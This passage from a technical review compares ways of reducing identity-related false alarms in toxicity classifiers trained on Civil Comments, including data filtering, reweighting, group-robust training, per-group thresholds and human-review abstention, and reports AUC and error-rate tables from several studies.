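| LSTM | 4% | 2% | 24% | 20% |

They concluded from the smaller ratio between the two rates that bias had fallen. For the logistic regression, the ratio fell from about 3 to 1.7. But the difference between the rates doubled from two percentage points to four, and the model wrongly flagged three times as many harmless identity comments as before. Much of that increase probably came from training on data that was half toxic, and a higher threshold might have reversed it.

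### Removing identity comments

Bikkanur and Zorian took the opposite approach, training one BERT on an ordinary mix of comments and another on the same number of comments that had no identity labels. The second model's overall AUC was 0.973, slightly above the first's 0.970.

| Group | BPSN AUC, ordinary | BPSN AUC, filtered | BNSP AUC, ordinary | BNSP AUC, filtered | Subgroup AUC, ordinary | Subgroup AUC, filtered |
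|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian | 0.870 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.927 | 0.861 | 0.817 |
| Muslim | 0.880 | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.938 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| Black | 0.850 | 0.913 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.866 | 0.837 |
| White | 0.870 | 0.918 | 0.974 | 0.958 | 0.870 | 0.850 |
| Christian | 0.936 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.935 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Female | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.937 | 0.927 |

The ordinary BERT scored a harmless comment about gay people above a toxic background comment 13% of the time, and filtering cut this to about 6%. But the opposite error, scoring a toxic comment about gay people below a harmless background comment, rose from about 3% to 7%. For most groups, the filtered model also got worse at separating toxic from harmless comments within the group. It no longer treated the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, but it had also been trained on fewer examples of abuse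 aimed at that group.

Bikkanur and Zorian suggest that the filtered BERT defaulted to "harmless" because its training data had 13 harmless comments for every toxic one, compared with 5 for the ordinary BERT. But the 5-to-1 ratio covers only the identity comments in the ordinary set. By their counts, the whole set had 11.5 harmless comments per toxic one, so the two training sets were almost equally unbalanced. The lack of a link between identity words and toxicity is a better explanation.

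The filtering was also incomplete. Vaidya and colleagues count only about 405,000 comments with identity labels among the 1.8 million, while the training data table lists about 1.29 million comments in the filtered set. At least 885,000 of those had no identity labels, and some must have mentioned identity groups. Removing every comment that mentions an identity group might change the scores more, in both directions.

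Vaidya and colleagues had more success with a network that learned to predict which groups a comment mentions as well as whether it is toxic. Errors on harmless comments that mention these groups counted three times as much in training. The network's average subgroup AUC was 0.941, compared with 0.932 for a similar network without these changes. They report BPSN AUCs about 5 to 7% higher than the baselines' for the Black, gay, Jewish and Muslim subgroups.

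Subgroup AUC also rose, so the network can't merely have lowered the scores of all comments about these groups. Precision and recall over the whole test set improved too. But Vaidya and colleagues made both changes at once, so it's unclear which helped. They also give no BNSP AUCs to show whether the network missed more abuse, and they left BERT for future work.

### Reweighting and group-robust training

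Surana compared three ways of training DistilBERT on the same Civil Comments data. With standard training, the model had an overall AUC of 0.940 and an error rate of 5.35%, but its error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on background comments.

The second way, reweighting, multiplied the penalty for each comment by

$$w = \frac{N}{G\,n_g}$$

where $N$ is the number of training comments, $G$ the number of groups and $n_g$ the size of the comment's group. The groups crossed identity with toxicity, so harmless comments about gay people formed one group and toxic ones another. Each group then had the same total weight, apart from a cap of 50 on any one comment, and mentioning an identity no longer predicted toxicity in the weighted data.

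The third method was group-robust training (Group DRO), which gives more weight to the groups where the model is currently doing worst. After each batch, it multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's average loss and $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change.

| Measure | Standard | Reweighted | Group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
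| BPSN AUC, gay or lesbian | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, white | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BPSN AUC, Black | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| BNSP AUC, white | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| BNSP AUC, Christian | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| Calibration error, all comments | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Extra calibration error, white | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Extra error rate, gay or lesbian | 16.5 points | 12.6 points | 13.7 points |
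| Extra error rate, white | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |

Reweighting raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities, including by 0.116 for gay or lesbian people, but it lowered overall AUC and every BNSP AUC that Surana could measure. Subgroup AUC hardly changed, so reweighting had shifted the scores of identity comments relative to other comments without making the model better at separating toxic identity comments from non-toxic ones. Much the same happened with the BERT that Bikkanur and Zorian trained on filtered data.

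Reweighting also made the model more confident in some of its mistakes. The average score of harmless comments about white people fell from 0.214 to 0.129, but the share scoring above 0.99 rose from zero to 3.8%. One of these comments, which says that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people, went from 0.68 to 0.99. A site that automatically removes only comments scoring above 0.99 would therefore have removed more of these harmless comments after reweighting.

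Group-robust training almost removed the subgroups' extra calibration error, but only because the model became badly calibrated on the background too. It also raised the average score of harmless comments about white people to 0.253, even though the BPSN AUC for that subgroup improved. The AUC can improve despite higher scores for harmless comments if the scores of toxic background comments rise even more. A better BPSN AUC therefore doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms at the threshold a site already uses.

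This was a weak test of the method, because Surana slowed the changes in group weights to keep training stable, and the background group still ended up with 83% of the weight. In *WILDS*, group-robust training gave the highest worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments.

Some of these results are uncertain because the subgroups are small. The test set has 276 comments about white people, so an error rate near 25% has a margin of about five points, and the change from 19.9 to 21.7 could easily be due to chance. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 94 harmless comments about gay or lesbian people. If that is the total, the 4.3% that scored above 0.99 after reweighting is four comments. The gains in BPSN AUC are more certain because all their confidence intervals exclude zero.

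Surana doesn't divide the errors into false alarms and misses, so the extra error rate doesn't measure a false-positive gap either. About a third of the test comments about white people seem to be toxic, so a model that flagged nothing would have an error rate of about 33% on them and less than 10% on the background, without any false positives.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that group-robust methods can increase false alarms at a fixed threshold. Their version of Civil Comments seems to contain only comments that mention one of eight identities. In the table, group resampling means training on equal numbers of comments from each group, and precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic. The last column is estimated from their average and balanced accuracies and the 17.5% share of comments that are toxic.

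| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Precision | Estimated FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.4% | 63.7% | 57.8% | 11% |
| Group-robust | 81.8% | 70.6% | 49.6% | 17% |
| Group resampling | 82.2% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 17% |

Both alternatives greatly improve worst-group accuracy. But the worst group here is probably toxic comments about some identity, and the models do better on it by flagging more comments of every kind. At this threshold, standard training would be less likely to flag a harmless comment about religion or race.

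### Separate thresholds and human review

A site might instead keep the standard model and change how it uses the scores. Surana gave each identity its own threshold, choosing the one that brought the group's error rate closest to the background's on validation data. On the test data, the gap for comments about white people fell from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and the gap for comments about Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2.

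Separate thresholds can still reduce false alarms. Raising a group's threshold either reduces the number of its harmless comments that are flagged or leaves it unchanged, and the site can keep raising it until the false-positive rates match. Surana aimed to equalise total errors, which a threshold often can't do because fewer false alarms mean more misses. A site that equalised false-positive rates would leave up more abuse of the groups that people attack most. It would also need a reliable way to detect which groups each new comment mentions.

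Surana also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's scores more or less extreme by the same factor. The best factor was exactly 1, or no change, for all three models. A single factor can't correct errors that differ between groups. Still, an identical result for three such different models is surprising and may point to a problem in the search for the best factor.

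Abstention helped more than these changes did. In abstention, the model leaves the comments it is least sure about for a person to judge. The table shows how the standard model's errors changed as it abstained more often.

| Share of comments the model decides | Error rate | Extra error, white | Extra error, Muslim | Extra error, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 points | 9.3 points | 3.6 points |
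| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 points | 3.7 points | 0.1 points |

Sending moderators the one comment in ten that the model was least confident about removed most of the gap for comments about Muslims. The gap for comments about white people stayed above 11 points even when moderators read three in ten, which few large sites could afford. The model was confident in many of its mistakes about race, so it didn't send those comments to moderators. After group-robust training, sending low-confidence comments to moderators made the problem worse, because the model's confidence no longer indicated whether it was right.

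### Choosing a model by its overall score

A developer who picks the model with the highest overall AUC will sometimes reject one that raises fewer false alarms about identity groups. Among Surana's three models, that developer would pick the one with standard training, which has the lowest BPSN AUC for every identity. Among the encoders that Duchêne and colleagues tested, the developer would prefer DistilBERT to ALBERT because its overall AUC is 0.001 higher, although its BPSN AUC is 0.026 lower. The developer can also end up with fewer false alarms by luck, as with Bikkanur and Zorian's filtered BERT, whose overall AUC was 0.003 higher.

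Developers face the same choice within a single model when they pick its settings and decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues measured how much lower worst-group accuracy was under each selection rule than under the best choice available. On Civil Comments, it was 13.7 percentage points lower on average when selecting by overall accuracy and 8.2 points lower when selecting by overall AUC. It was only 3.2 points lower when selecting by accuracy on whichever class, toxic or harmless, the model classified less accurately, a rule that needs no identity labels. These losses varied widely between training methods and runs.

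Worst-group accuracy isn't the right target for every site, because flagging more comments can raise it. A site mainly concerned about false alarms could shortlist models with similar overall AUCs, set each model's threshold to catch the same share of toxic comments, and compare false-positive rates for each group. It would also have to decide how much more abuse of those groups it is willing to miss, since a higher BPSN AUC came with a lower BNSP AUC in Surana's experiment and for most groups in Bikkanur and Zorian's.
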